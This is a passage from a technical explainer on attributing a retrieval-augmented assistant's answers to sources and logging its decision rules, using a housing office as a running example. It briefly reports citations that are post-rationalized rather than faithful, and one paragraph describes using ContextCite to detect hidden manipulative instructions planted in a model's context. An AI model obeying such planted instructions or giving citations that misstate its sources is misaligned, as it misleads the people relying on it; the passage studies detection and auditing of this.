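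The result applies only to the exact wording. If the model without Repairs 4.2 would have written "within one day" instead of "within 24 hours", the probability of the original sentence could fall sharply even though the promise is the same. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, distinguish whether a passage's text contributed to the answer from whether the knowledge in it did. A reviewer who cares about the promise should also generate a draft without the passage and check whether the promise is still there.

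The result also depends on earlier sentences in the draft. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so removing the source of the birth year may barely change the probability of the age. Similarly, in the office's draft, "so please be at home until tomorrow evening" might follow from the 24-hour promise. To find its source, the reviewer would have to trace the sentence containing that promise.

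Removing a single sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. In another of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the context is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Removing whole passages is safer, but a passage that begins "This also applies to hot water" still depends on the one before it for its meaning.

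### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose the office adds its tenants' handbook to the search index, and a later prompt contains both Repairs 4.2 (A) and a handbook passage with the same commitment (B). The probability of "An engineer will visit within 24 hours" is:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A alone | 0.87 |
| B alone | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

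Leave-one-out gives passage A a score of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and passage B a score of 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03. The model would almost never have written the promise if both passages were removed, but someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the promise came from parametric knowledge.

The Shapley value averages each passage's effect over the two orders in which the office could add them:

- A: ½ × [(0.87 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.88)] = 0.395
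- B: ½ × [(0.88 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.87)] = 0.405

The Shapley values add up to 0.80, the full difference between including both passages and including neither. They show that the passages mattered, but not that either one was enough by itself. The leave-one-out scores correctly predict that deleting one passage will hardly change the draft. If the office lengthens its target to 48 hours and corrects only Repairs 4.2, the assistant may keep promising 24 hours because of the handbook. Nobody could predict this from the Shapley values alone.

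With few passages, the office can run every possible combination and keep the whole table instead of choosing between the scores. Three passages have eight combinations, ten have 1,024, and a prompt with 98 sentences has far too many to try.

### ContextCite step by step

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite estimates the scores from a small random selection of these combinations. It works much like LIME, but it treats every combination as equally important, whereas LIME gives more weight to those close to the original. The steps are:

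1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on that subset and calculate the probability p of the original answer, or of one statement in it.
4. Convert p to a logit, which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present. Its weights are the scores.

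The linear model has the form

logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if the subset includes source i and 0 otherwise. A method called LASSO chooses the weights. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

The LASSO penalty is why 32 runs were enough for the 98 sentences in the example. An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as it has weights to estimate. With LASSO and random subsets of this kind, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In the example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the answer. Removing both changed the logit by roughly the sum of the changes from removing each one alone, so a linear model described the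 answer well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also checked how often a generated statement depends on only a few sentences in its context. They removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, and counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts. Single words were harder to score, possibly because an answer depends on many words at once and their effects are less independent.

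The linear model fits the two duplicate passages badly. Fitted to all four combinations without the penalty, it gives A a weight of 2.15 and B a weight of 2.24. It then makes these predictions:

| Passages | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| A alone | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| B alone | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Both passages get a substantial score, which improves on leave-one-out. But the model predicts that removing either one will lower the probability by more than 0.2, while the actual drop is at most 0.03. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few random combinations and checking the predictions against them before trusting the scores.

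### The two ContextCite metrics

The top-k log-probability drop is a version of comprehensiveness for sources. It is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the analyst removes the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = ln p(all sources) − ln p(all except the top k)

For the duplicate passages, removing only B gives a drop of ln(0.90 / 0.87) = 0.03, while removing both gives ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. A jump like this between k = 1 and k = 2 suggests duplication.

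The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the sources' scores together. The analyst draws random subsets of the sources and adds up the scores in each subset. The sums predict how the subsets rank by how probable they make the answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, so 1 means a perfect match.

Because the LDS uses only the order, it can be high even when the predictions have large errors. In the example, ContextCite's weights and the leave-one-out scores both predict the correct order (neither, A alone, B alone, both), so both have an LDS of 1. But the leave-one-out scores, 0.02 and 0.03, add up to only 0.05, while the two passages together raised the probability by 0.80. An office that wants to predict the effect of removing a passage should therefore also measure the size of the errors.

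Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and averaged attention weights. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also beat a method that scored each source by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the statement's, so ablation identified what the model had used better than similarity to the answer did.

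Trinh and colleagues later found that no method was consistently best. When Qwen3 8B answered one set of questions that require several documents, removing the top source chosen by AttriBoT lowered the answer's log-probability by 92, compared with 45 for the one chosen by ContextCite. But ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS, 0.87 against 0.85. They argue that each metric gives higher scores to methods that resemble it. Measuring the drop from removing a single source is almost the same calculation as leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates, and the LDS tests the predictions that ContextCite learns to make.

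ContextCite scores can also help to find errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to check whether its own answers to 2,000 questions were correct. The checks were more reliable when the model received only the top-scoring sources instead of the whole context. The idea is that a statement is suspect if the sources behind it don't support it, and the sources behind the heater promise don't.

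In another test, the context contained a hidden instruction meant to manipulate the answer, and ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. However, one test set contained only 20 handwritten attacks, and another contained only the 22 that had worked out of 1,000 automated attempts. In one case where ContextCite did not rank the hidden instruction first, the instruction had changed the answer only subtly.

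### Cheaper methods

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs per answer in these tests, although the same runs can score every statement in it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, set out to make leave-one-out cheaper instead. They combined several shortcuts:

- **Reusing calculations.** The text before a removed source is the same in every run, so the software can store the model's calculations for it. In practice, this made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster without changing the scores beyond rounding errors.
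- **Starting with paragraphs.** The software removes whole paragraphs first, then tests sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model calculates the probability of the large model's answer. The scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

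Together these can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues judged AttriBoT mainly by how well it found the sources with exceptionally high leave-one-out scores in the large model, so it also has leave-one-out's weaknesses. For example, if Repairs 4.2 and the handbook passage are in different paragraphs of the prompt, removing either paragraph changes little. The software might then discard both paragraphs before testing any of their sentences.

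*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that does most of its computation once, in advance. AT2 uses the model's attention weights. Some attention heads attend closely to the facts behind a statement and others attend to unrelated text, so AT2 learns a coefficient for each head. A source's score is the sum of the attention it receives from the statement's tokens, weighted by each head's coefficient.

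AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 example answers with 32 random ablations each, or 64,000 runs in all. It then scores a new answer in less than half the time of one run. On context from four datasets, it performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the attention weights performed poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The coefficients are specific to one model's attention heads, however, so the office would have to learn new ones whenever it changed its model.

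AT2 can also trace an answer to the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they reply. A passage may shape this reasoning, which then shapes the reply. If the analyst removes the passage but keeps the reasoning, the passage could get a low score for the same reason as the birth date in the earlier example.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time but measure more than the probability of the words in the answer. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the sentence. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

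JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and each sum runs over all the tokens. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, if no token has a nonzero probability in both. A sentence's score is the sum of the divergences at every position in the answer.

Suppose the model gives "24" a probability of 0.6 and "48" a probability of 0.4 just before it writes "24". Removing a certain sentence leaves "24" at 0.6 but moves the other 0.4 from "48" to "72". The log-probability drop at this position is zero, but the divergence is 0.28 because the sentence affected what the model might have written instead. The divergence has no sign, so a high score doesn't show that the sentence made the actual answer more likely.

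Li and colleagues tested the method on three question sets with four small models and reported accuracy about 10.7% higher on average than earlier methods. They counted a result as accurate if the top sentence matched the one the dataset marked as containing the answer. This tests whether a sentence supports the answer, although the method is meant to measure whether it influenced the answer. If a model had relied on a different sentence, a method that correctly identified it would have been marked wrong.

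The method requires one run per sentence, so longer contexts take more computation. One of the question sets averaged 94 sentences per context, and at that length ContextCite with 32 runs takes less computation.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Work for 98 sentences | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a supplied answer | 99 runs | Removing this sentence alone makes the answer less likely |
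| ContextCite | Probability of a supplied answer | 32 runs in the published example | The sentence tends to raise the answer's probability across random subsets |
| AttriBoT | The same, plus a smaller related model for the largest savings | Fewer or smaller runs than leave-one-out | An estimate of a high leave-one-out score |
| AT2 | Attention weights or other internal values | Less than half a run, after 64,000 training runs | The heads that best predict ablation effects attend to the sentence |
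| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | 99 runs | Removing the sentence changes what the model predicts |

None of these methods works directly if the office uses a supplier's model that returns only text. The office could have a smaller open model calculate the probability of the supplier's answer, but Liu and colleagues tested this only with small and large models from the same family, which share an architecture and training data. More directly, the office could generate many drafts with the passage and many without it. If the heater promise appears in 13 of 20 drafts with Winter support 2.1 and in 1 of 20 without it, the passage very probably caused the promise. Someone has to read the drafts, since the same promise can appear in different words. Twenty drafts per version would also be too few to detect a small effect.

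### When the model already knows the answer

Every method that measures a passage's influence by removing it has difficulty with parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. Removing a passage from the prompt leaves that knowledge in place, so if the model would have written "24 hours" without Repairs 4.2, that passage will get a score near zero.

Trinh and colleagues measured this effect by controlling part of what the models knew. They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B), training each one further on a set of cybersecurity documents. The models then answered multiple-choice questions. With no passages in the prompt, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

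Each of the 1,987 questions came with six text segments, three from documents used in fine-tuning and three from documents kept out of it. Trinh and colleagues scored the segments with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and continues with the parts that matter most. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context.

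For each question, they compared how a method ranked the segments before and after fine-tuning. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. With the setting they used,

agreement = ½ × (A₁ + A₂/2 + A₃/4 + …)

where A₁ is 1 if both lists have the same segment at the top and 0 otherwise, A₂ is the share of segments that their top twos have in common, and so on. Average agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the model and method. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.33, so the lowest results were barely better than chance.

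A passage's score can fall when the model also learns the passage's information in training. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage which contributes to an answer should keep its rank in this case. Under Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition, a score measures the effect of removing the passage from a particular model's prompt. Removal has less effect once the model knows the fact, so the score should fall, though they note that users may find this unintuitive. Under either view, a reviewer can't compare scores from before and after a model update as if they described only the passages.

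Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could show where an answer came from. They treated segments with relatively high scores as context that the model had used, and the rest as covered by knowledge stored in its parameters. They checked these labels against the origin of each segment, using only questions that the model could answer without context after fine-tuning but not before. The best method got 52% of the labels right, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also tried every possible cut-off for the scores, and the results were just as close to chance.

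This test is harder to interpret than the ranking test because the correct label records which documents a segment came from, not whether the model used it. The fine-tuned model could already answer all of these questions with no context, so it may not have needed the unfamiliar segments either. If so, low scores for both kinds of segment would be correct. The result shows that a segment's score can't be used to infer its origin, but it doesn't measure how often the methods misjudge a segment's influence.

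A low leave-one-out score can therefore have at least three explanations. For the 24-hour promise and Repairs 4.2, a few more runs can help to separate them:

| Situation | All passages | Without Repairs 4.2 | Only Repairs 4.2 | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is irrelevant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Another passage repeats it | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| The model already knows the fact | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

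The score is 0.02 or less in every row. The run with no passages identifies the third case, and the run with only Repairs 4.2 distinguishes the first from the second. In the third case, the runs prove that the model didn't need the passage, but not that it didn't use the passage when it was there. The passage still matters for the tenant because the office's policy entitles her to the visit, wherever the model got the number.

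Trinh and colleagues found duplication as well as prior knowledge in their data. In Qwen3 32B before fine-tuning, the three segments that TracLLM ranked highest alone recovered all the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing them lost only 44% of that gain, so the remaining segments must have supplied much of the same information.

Fine-tuning is an imperfect stand-in for pretraining, a model's original training. Trinh and colleagues used it because developers rarely publish their training data, so nobody can be sure which facts a public model has seen. But they trained their models on a narrow set of documents three times, just before the test. In pretraining, a fact may appear once or thousands of times, in different wordings and among trillions of other tokens. The fine-tuning also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. Trinh and colleagues recommend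 repeating the tests with other settings and kinds of fine-tuning. The models had also answered many questions correctly before fine-tuning, so some of the supposedly new segments may have contained facts they had already learned. The direction of the effect is easy to explain, but its size could be quite different in an ordinary assistant.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

The assistant's own citations don't establish which passages shaped its answer, though they require no extra work to collect. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the reader can't tell from the text whether it is faithful. It is faithful if the model took the answer from the document, and unfaithful if the model already had the answer from training and then found a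 document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

How a system produces citations affects how likely they are to be faithful, meaning that the cited documents influenced the answer. Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents to cite. According to Wallat and colleagues, these citations are unfaithful by design, because the documents had no influence on the answer. A model that writes citations along with its answer may produce faithful ones, but is not guaranteed to.

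Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from retrieved documents. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. The experiment used real search questions and Wikipedia passages:

1. The model answered each question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
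2. The researchers picked a cited statement from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added those words to the end of another document that the model had not cited for the statement.
4. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its context.

If the model now cited the altered document for the statement, Wallat and colleagues took this as a sign that it was matching words, since the bare phrase "Emperor penguin" says nothing about which penguin is the biggest. The new answer contained the old statement in 63% to 70% of cases. The results depended on the type of document:

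| Document that received the extra words | Share cited |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the share of altered documents that Command R+ cited in one of the three conditions, so it does not estimate how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

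The experiment is good evidence that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but weaker evidence that the model answered from memory. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" comes close to supporting the answer, which may be why the model cited relevant documents far more often than random ones. The added words could also have influenced the new answer, in which case citing the document that contains them would be partly faithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that they studied only one model and one set of questions.

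Khan and Bhuyan ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found lower rates, between 3% and 15%. But they counted citations that moved and used a different model, so the lower rates don't show that citations have become more faithful since 2024.

Wallat and colleagues also propose a test that the office could run on its own drafts. If someone changes the relevant fact in a cited document, a faithful system should change either its statement or its source. The office could change "24 hours" to "36 hours" in a test copy of Repairs 4.2 and generate the reply again:

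| New draft | Citation | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | Repairs 4.2 | The statement follows the passage |
| 24 hours | Repairs 4.2 | The citation is wrong, and the number came from somewhere else |
| 24 hours | The handbook, or none | The model used another source or its parametric knowledge |

An unusual number works best because the model is unlikely to produce it without using the passage. But the test only shows what the model does with the altered passage. A model that has learned that 24 hours is common might give that answer without using the original passage, yet still copy a surprising number when one appears. The first row therefore does not prove that the original citation was faithful.

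A log should also show which words each citation covers. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, the question is how long a character was in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the title of the book, which was already in the question, and none for "three months". This answer would still score well on a count of correct citations. The office's automatic check only requires a citation in every sentence, so it would also pass a sentence that cited a source for "heating" but not for "24 hours".

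### Training a model to cite what it used

Because ablation can test a citation, it can also be used to train a model to cite. *SelfCite* (2025), as Li and colleagues describe it, removes the cited text and measures how far the statement's probability drops, then keeps only the cited text and measures how close the probability stays to its original value. A citation scores well if the cited text is both necessary and sufficient for the statement. Training then makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring citations, without human labels.

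Suppose the reward is the sum of the two changes in log-probability. In the first pair of rows below, the model learns the 24-hour target only from Repairs 4.2. In the second pair, it already knows the target:

| Model's knowledge | Passage cited | All passages | Without the cited one | Only the cited one | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know | Repairs 4.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 2.17 |
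| Doesn't know | Winter support 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Already knows | Repairs 4.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Already knows | Winter support 2.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.02 |

The right citation scores 4.37 higher than the wrong one when the model doesn't know the target, but only 0.03 higher when it does. A small chance difference in wording could reverse the 0.03 gap, and training would then reward the wrong citation for a statement that Repairs 4.2 fully supports.

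Duplicate passages also distort the reward. When the prompt contains both Repairs 4.2 and the handbook passage, citing only Repairs 4.2 gives a reward of about −0.01, while citing both gives 2.20. The model would learn to cite every passage that repeats a fact, although an officer needs only one to check it.

Trinh and colleagues give SelfCite's reward as an example of where treating attribution scores as direct evidence could mislead. They did not test SelfCite, so it is unknown how much this harms its citations. The risk should be greatest for common knowledge and smallest for facts found only in the office's documents, such as the age limit for heaters. A developer could reduce the risk by calculating the probability of each training statement without any passages and leaving out those the model would have written anyway.

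## Recording thresholds and other decision rules

A probability or similarity score has no effect until the office's software applies a rule to it, such as the threshold of 0.60 for letters. The log can hold an exact copy of that rule.

An inferred rule is an if-then statement that an analyst fits afterwards to describe a model's behaviour, such as "letters that mention heating and weeks are urgent". The system did not use the rule to produce its outputs, and the model's output for the next letter may not follow it. On a screen, however, an inferred rule can look the same as an executed one.

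### Executed rules around a text model

The housing office could have at least seven kinds of executed rule:

| Kind of rule | Example | Input values to log | Action if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification threshold | Probability of at least 0.70 | Probability, threshold | Mark the message urgent |
| Keyword list | "Gas" or "smoke" | Words matched, version of the list | Alert the emergency team |
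| Retrieval cut-off | Reranker score of at least 0.50 | Each candidate's score | Put the passage in the prompt |
| Source filter | Policy has expired | Expiry date, date of the search | Leave the passage out |
| Safety filter | Draft contains another tenant's details | Text matched, or the filter's score | Block the draft |
| Abstention rule | No passage reaches the cut-off | Highest score | Send a fixed reply without calling the model |
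| Human override | An officer changes the label | Original label, officer's role, reason | Replace the label |

Every entry also needs the rule's identifier and version, its result, its place in the order of evaluation and the action the software took.

Some kinds need more than this. If a safety filter is itself a model, the entry also needs that model's version. After an abstention, the tenant might receive "We could not find a policy on this". A language model could also have written that sentence, so the log must show which component produced it. Nobody can recompute an officer's override from the input values, so the officer has to give the reason at the time.

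### One score and two thresholds

The tenant's web message had a probability of 0.80, which made it urgent at the threshold of 0.70. Suppose the office raises the threshold to 0.85 the next day because the urgent queue has grown too long. A neighbour then sends the same words. The probability is again 0.80 and every word has the same influence score, but this message is routine only because the threshold has changed.

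The log should record the threshold value and version that the software used, because a rule's name, such as "web urgency threshold", stays the same when the value changes. A reviewer who had only the name would look up the current value, find 0.85, and might conclude that the software had wrongly marked the first message urgent. Dates can mislead too. If one of the office's servers loads the new settings an hour late, the software can apply different thresholds to two messages that arrive in the same minute. The log should also record the unrounded probability, since a score shown as 0.85 could be 0.847.

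This entry would show why the neighbour's message was marked routine, but not whether 0.85 was a sensible threshold, which depends on how many urgent messages fall below it. The version number should link to a record of who approved the change, why, and what test results they had.

### Rules that did not apply

Suppose the office adds a safeguard to go with the higher threshold. A message about a heating failure in a home with a young child is urgent whatever its score. Later rules override earlier ones. If the tenant's message had arrived under these rules, the log might contain:

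| Order | Rule and version | Input values | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgency threshold, v12 | Probability 0.80, threshold 0.85 | Not met | Mark routine |
| 2 | Gas or smoke, v4 | No matching words | Not met | None |
| 3 | Young child without heating, v3 | "heating off", "baby" | Met | Change to urgent |
| 4 | Repair already open, v2 | No open repair found | Not met | None |

Without the entry for rule 3, the final label would look like an error, because 0.80 is below 0.85. The entry for rule 4 is useful even though the rule changed nothing, because it shows that the software found no open repair. The tenant had rung twice about the heating, so staff may never have recorded her calls.

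A rule that does not apply can also cause a wrong decision. Suppose another tenant writes "newborn", which is missing from version 3 of the safeguard's word list, and the message stays routine. If the log shows that the rule ran and found no match, the office knows to add the word. If the log lists only the rules that applied, the reviewer can't tell whether the rule found no match, crashed, was never installed or was never reached. The result field therefore needs separate values for "met", "not met", "not reached" and "error".

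The order of the rules can also change the outcome. Suppose rule 4 returns a message to the routine queue when a repair is already open. If the tenant had an open repair, her message would be marked routine because rule 4 runs last. If rules 3 and 4 were swapped, the same message would be marked urgent. Other systems stop at the first rule that applies, so the log should also record how the software resolves conflicts.

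### The decision log of a policy engine

A policy engine is software that evaluates rules kept separately from the main program. The program sends it the facts of a case and receives a decision. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the record that one open-source engine can produce. For the tenant's message, the main fields might contain:

| Field | What it holds | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
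| `decision_id` | A unique identifier for the decision | A long code |
| `path` | The policy that the program queried | housing/messages/priority |
| `bundles` | The revision of each package of rules | Revision 12 |
| `input` | The facts the program supplied | Probability 0.80, words matched |
| `result` | The decision | Urgent |
| `timestamp` | When the engine decided | Date and time |
| `nd_builtin_cache` | Results of functions that may give a different answer next time | No open repair found |

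The last field is important for replay, which means running a logged case again under the recorded versions and settings. Rule 4 depends on the repairs database, which may have changed by the time a reviewer repeats the case. With the stored answer, the reviewer can still reproduce the decision. However, Open Policy Agent drops this field when it would make an entry too large to upload.

The engine can also list the rules behind a decision if whoever wrote them gave them identifiers. But the list covers only rules that were "successfully evaluated", so it would include the child safeguard and leave out the gas rule. The office could fill this gap by having its policy return the outcome of all four rules along with the label, since the `result` field can hold any kind of data.

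Other settings deliberately remove evidence. The office can erase personal data from an entry before uploading it, and the entry then lists the erased fields, so a reviewer knows what is missing. A "drop" rule removes whole entries, and one documented example drops those for requests that the policy allowed. If the housing office dropped routine decisions to save space, it would lose the record of every urgent message that its rules had missed. The engine also discards entries that arrive faster than a configured limit, so a missing entry doesn't prove that there was no decision.

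Styra, which first developed Open Policy Agent, includes a "reason" field in its list of log fields for why the engine made the decision. A reason typed by hand can go out of date. After the threshold changed to 0.85, a message could still carry the reason "score below 0.70".

A revision number is useful only as long as someone keeps a copy of that revision. The Government of Canada's 2021 rules for automated decision systems require departments to keep all released versions of any proprietary components. The government also reserves the right to test those versions in an audit.

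### Instructions in a prompt

The assistant's standing instructions might include "Offer heaters only to tenants aged 65 or over". Although this is worded as a rule, no code compares the tenant's age with 65. The model processes the instruction as text, along with the letter and the passages, and the instruction may or may not change the draft.

The log proves that the model received the instruction. If the draft offers heaters to a young family, the model did not follow the instruction. If the draft doesn't mention heaters, the model may have followed the instruction or left them out for some other reason. The office can compare drafts written with and without the instruction, as it could with a passage, but even a large difference would not guarantee that the model will follow the instruction next time.

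*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that happened to include both kinds of safeguard. The researchers gave three commercial models questions with source texts and told them to return "N/A" if the sources did not contain the answer. When the answer was missing, the models often guessed. Many guesses were correct, perhaps because the models had learned the same Wikipedia material in training. When there were no sources at all, the researchers' software returned "N/A" without calling a model.

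The office could do the same with the age limit. Its software could look up the tenant's date of birth and leave Winter support 2.1 out of the prompt if she is under 65. This rule could also go wrong, for example if the date of birth is missing, but the log would show the value the software used.

### Thresholds outside the model

A simple comparison can't settle whether a policy supports a promise. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, use a language model to judge the support and a fixed threshold to decide what happens next:

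1. The model turns the retrieved passages into short facts that bear on the question.
2. It drafts an answer and a brief rationale from those facts.
3. A separate prompt asks the model how well the facts support the draft, which gives a score from 0 to 1.
4. If the score is at or above the threshold, the software returns the draft. Otherwise, it has the model revise the draft.

Only the comparison in step 4 is a rule that the software executes. Suppose the office sets the threshold at 0.70. If the heater promise scores 0.30 because the facts include the age limit, the software sends it back for revision. But if the model omits the age limit in step 1, the same promise might score 0.95 and pass. The software would have applied the rule correctly, so the reviewer would have to compare the facts with the original passage to find the error.

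PAVE's audit trace contains the facts, the draft, the rationale, the score and the final answer. It doesn't include the threshold for revision, and the paper doesn't report the value used. A reviewer who found a score of 0.68 could not tell whether the draft should have gone back for revision. Comparing the draft with the final answer would not always help, since a revision can leave the wording unchanged.

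Huang and colleagues tested PAVE with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and kept the search component the same throughout:

| System | Biomedical questions | Questions with short answers in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| Facts weighted by importance, no support score | 69.8% | 47.7% |
| Support score on the raw passages | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| PAVE | 73.3% | 95.1% |

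The full procedure was the most accurate, but the experiment doesn't show how much the threshold contributed. No version extracted unweighted facts without also scoring and revising the draft, and the paper doesn't report how often a low score triggered a revision. In a sample of 100 short-answer questions, the median answer was 71 tokens long with support scoring alone and 2 with PAVE. The shorter answers may explain some of the gain, although the marking was meant to accept correct answers that were worded differently. Huang and colleagues expect the trace to make human review easier, but they did not test this.

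Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a threshold that applies before the model writes anything. They are concerned with pages whose publishers have a stake in the question, such as a company that compares its own product with its rivals'. A page gets four ratings between 0 and 1, for incentive (I), one-sided advocacy (A), lack of disclosure (O) and apparent independence (P). Its score is

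S = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

Ratings of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75 give a score of 0.61. A single zero rating makes the score zero, so a page that fully discloses its interest scores 0 no matter how strong its incentive is.

A query then gets a closer review if its average page score, with more weight on higher-ranked pages, is at least 0.50 and at least two individual pages score 0.50 or higher. Suppose a search returns three pages with scores of 1.00, 0.25 and 0.25, in that order. The weighted average is 0.60, but the query doesn't qualify because only one page reaches 0.50. If the log recorded only the average, the rule would appear to have failed.

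For each page, the system can pass it, keep it with a note about the publisher's interest, exclude it, or send it to a person. A page that nobody could open goes to a person and never passes automatically. Much of this design is still a proposal:

| Part | What Zhou, Qian and colleagues tested | What they only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Page ratings | One person's ratings for each of 186 real pages | Two people rating the same pages |
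| Query threshold | Mainly 400 invented queries with artificial search results, plus 20 queries with real pages | Archived results from new, natural queries |
| Selecting queries from their wording | Rewordings of the invented queries | Natural queries with independent labels |
| Page actions | Pass, exclude and review, based on the human ratings | A trained classifier, and notes about publishers' interests |
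| Effect on answers | Not tested | Answers written with and without the triage |

The choice of threshold greatly affected the workload. Of the 400 invented queries, 163 qualified for review at 0.40, 105 at 0.50 and 67 at 0.60. On the real pages, excluding everything at or above 0.50 kept 61.7% of the evidence, weighted by rank, while a threshold of 0.40 kept only 45.9%. These figures do not show whether 0.50 leads to better answers. A text model selecting queries from their wording alone found only 49% of those that met the rule.

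Zhou, Qian and colleagues recommend logging each page's address, rank, evidence, ratings, uncertainty and action. They also recommend logging excluded pages, because an excluded page may have been the only support for a claim. The office would need to add the threshold and its version.

### Inferring a rule from altered texts

The office's neural network learned from examples rather than written rules, but an analyst can still look for a rule that predicts its labels. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the team that created LIME, searches for a few words that almost guarantee the label even when the rest of the text changes. In one example, the words "not" and "bad" were enough for a sentiment classifier to label a sentence positive.

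Their method alters a text by replacing some words with others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. "Weeks" might become "days". If x is the original text, z is an altered version and A is a rule that holds for x, then

precision(A) = P(z gets the same label as x, given that A holds for z)

coverage(A) = P(A holds for z)

Suppose an analyst makes 1,000 altered versions of the tenant's letter and tries three rules:

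| Words the letter must contain | Versions covered | Urgent | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weeks" | 400 | 328 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| "heating", "weeks" | 200 | 194 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| "heating", "weeks", "baby" | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and then prefer the rule with the highest coverage, which here is "heating" and "weeks". However, 194 out of 200 is not quite enough evidence that a rule meets this threshold, because a rule with a true precision of exactly 0.95 would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The method therefore keeps sampling until there is enough evidence that the precision is above or below 0.95. A result of 1,940 out of 2,000 would be enough.

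The precision of 0.97 was measured on altered versions of one letter. Another tenant might write "Thank you for fixing our heating two weeks ago", which contains both words and is not urgent. The office can check the rule against the real letters it has stored. If 150 of them contain both words and the classifier marked 108 of those urgent, the rule's precision on real letters is only 0.72.

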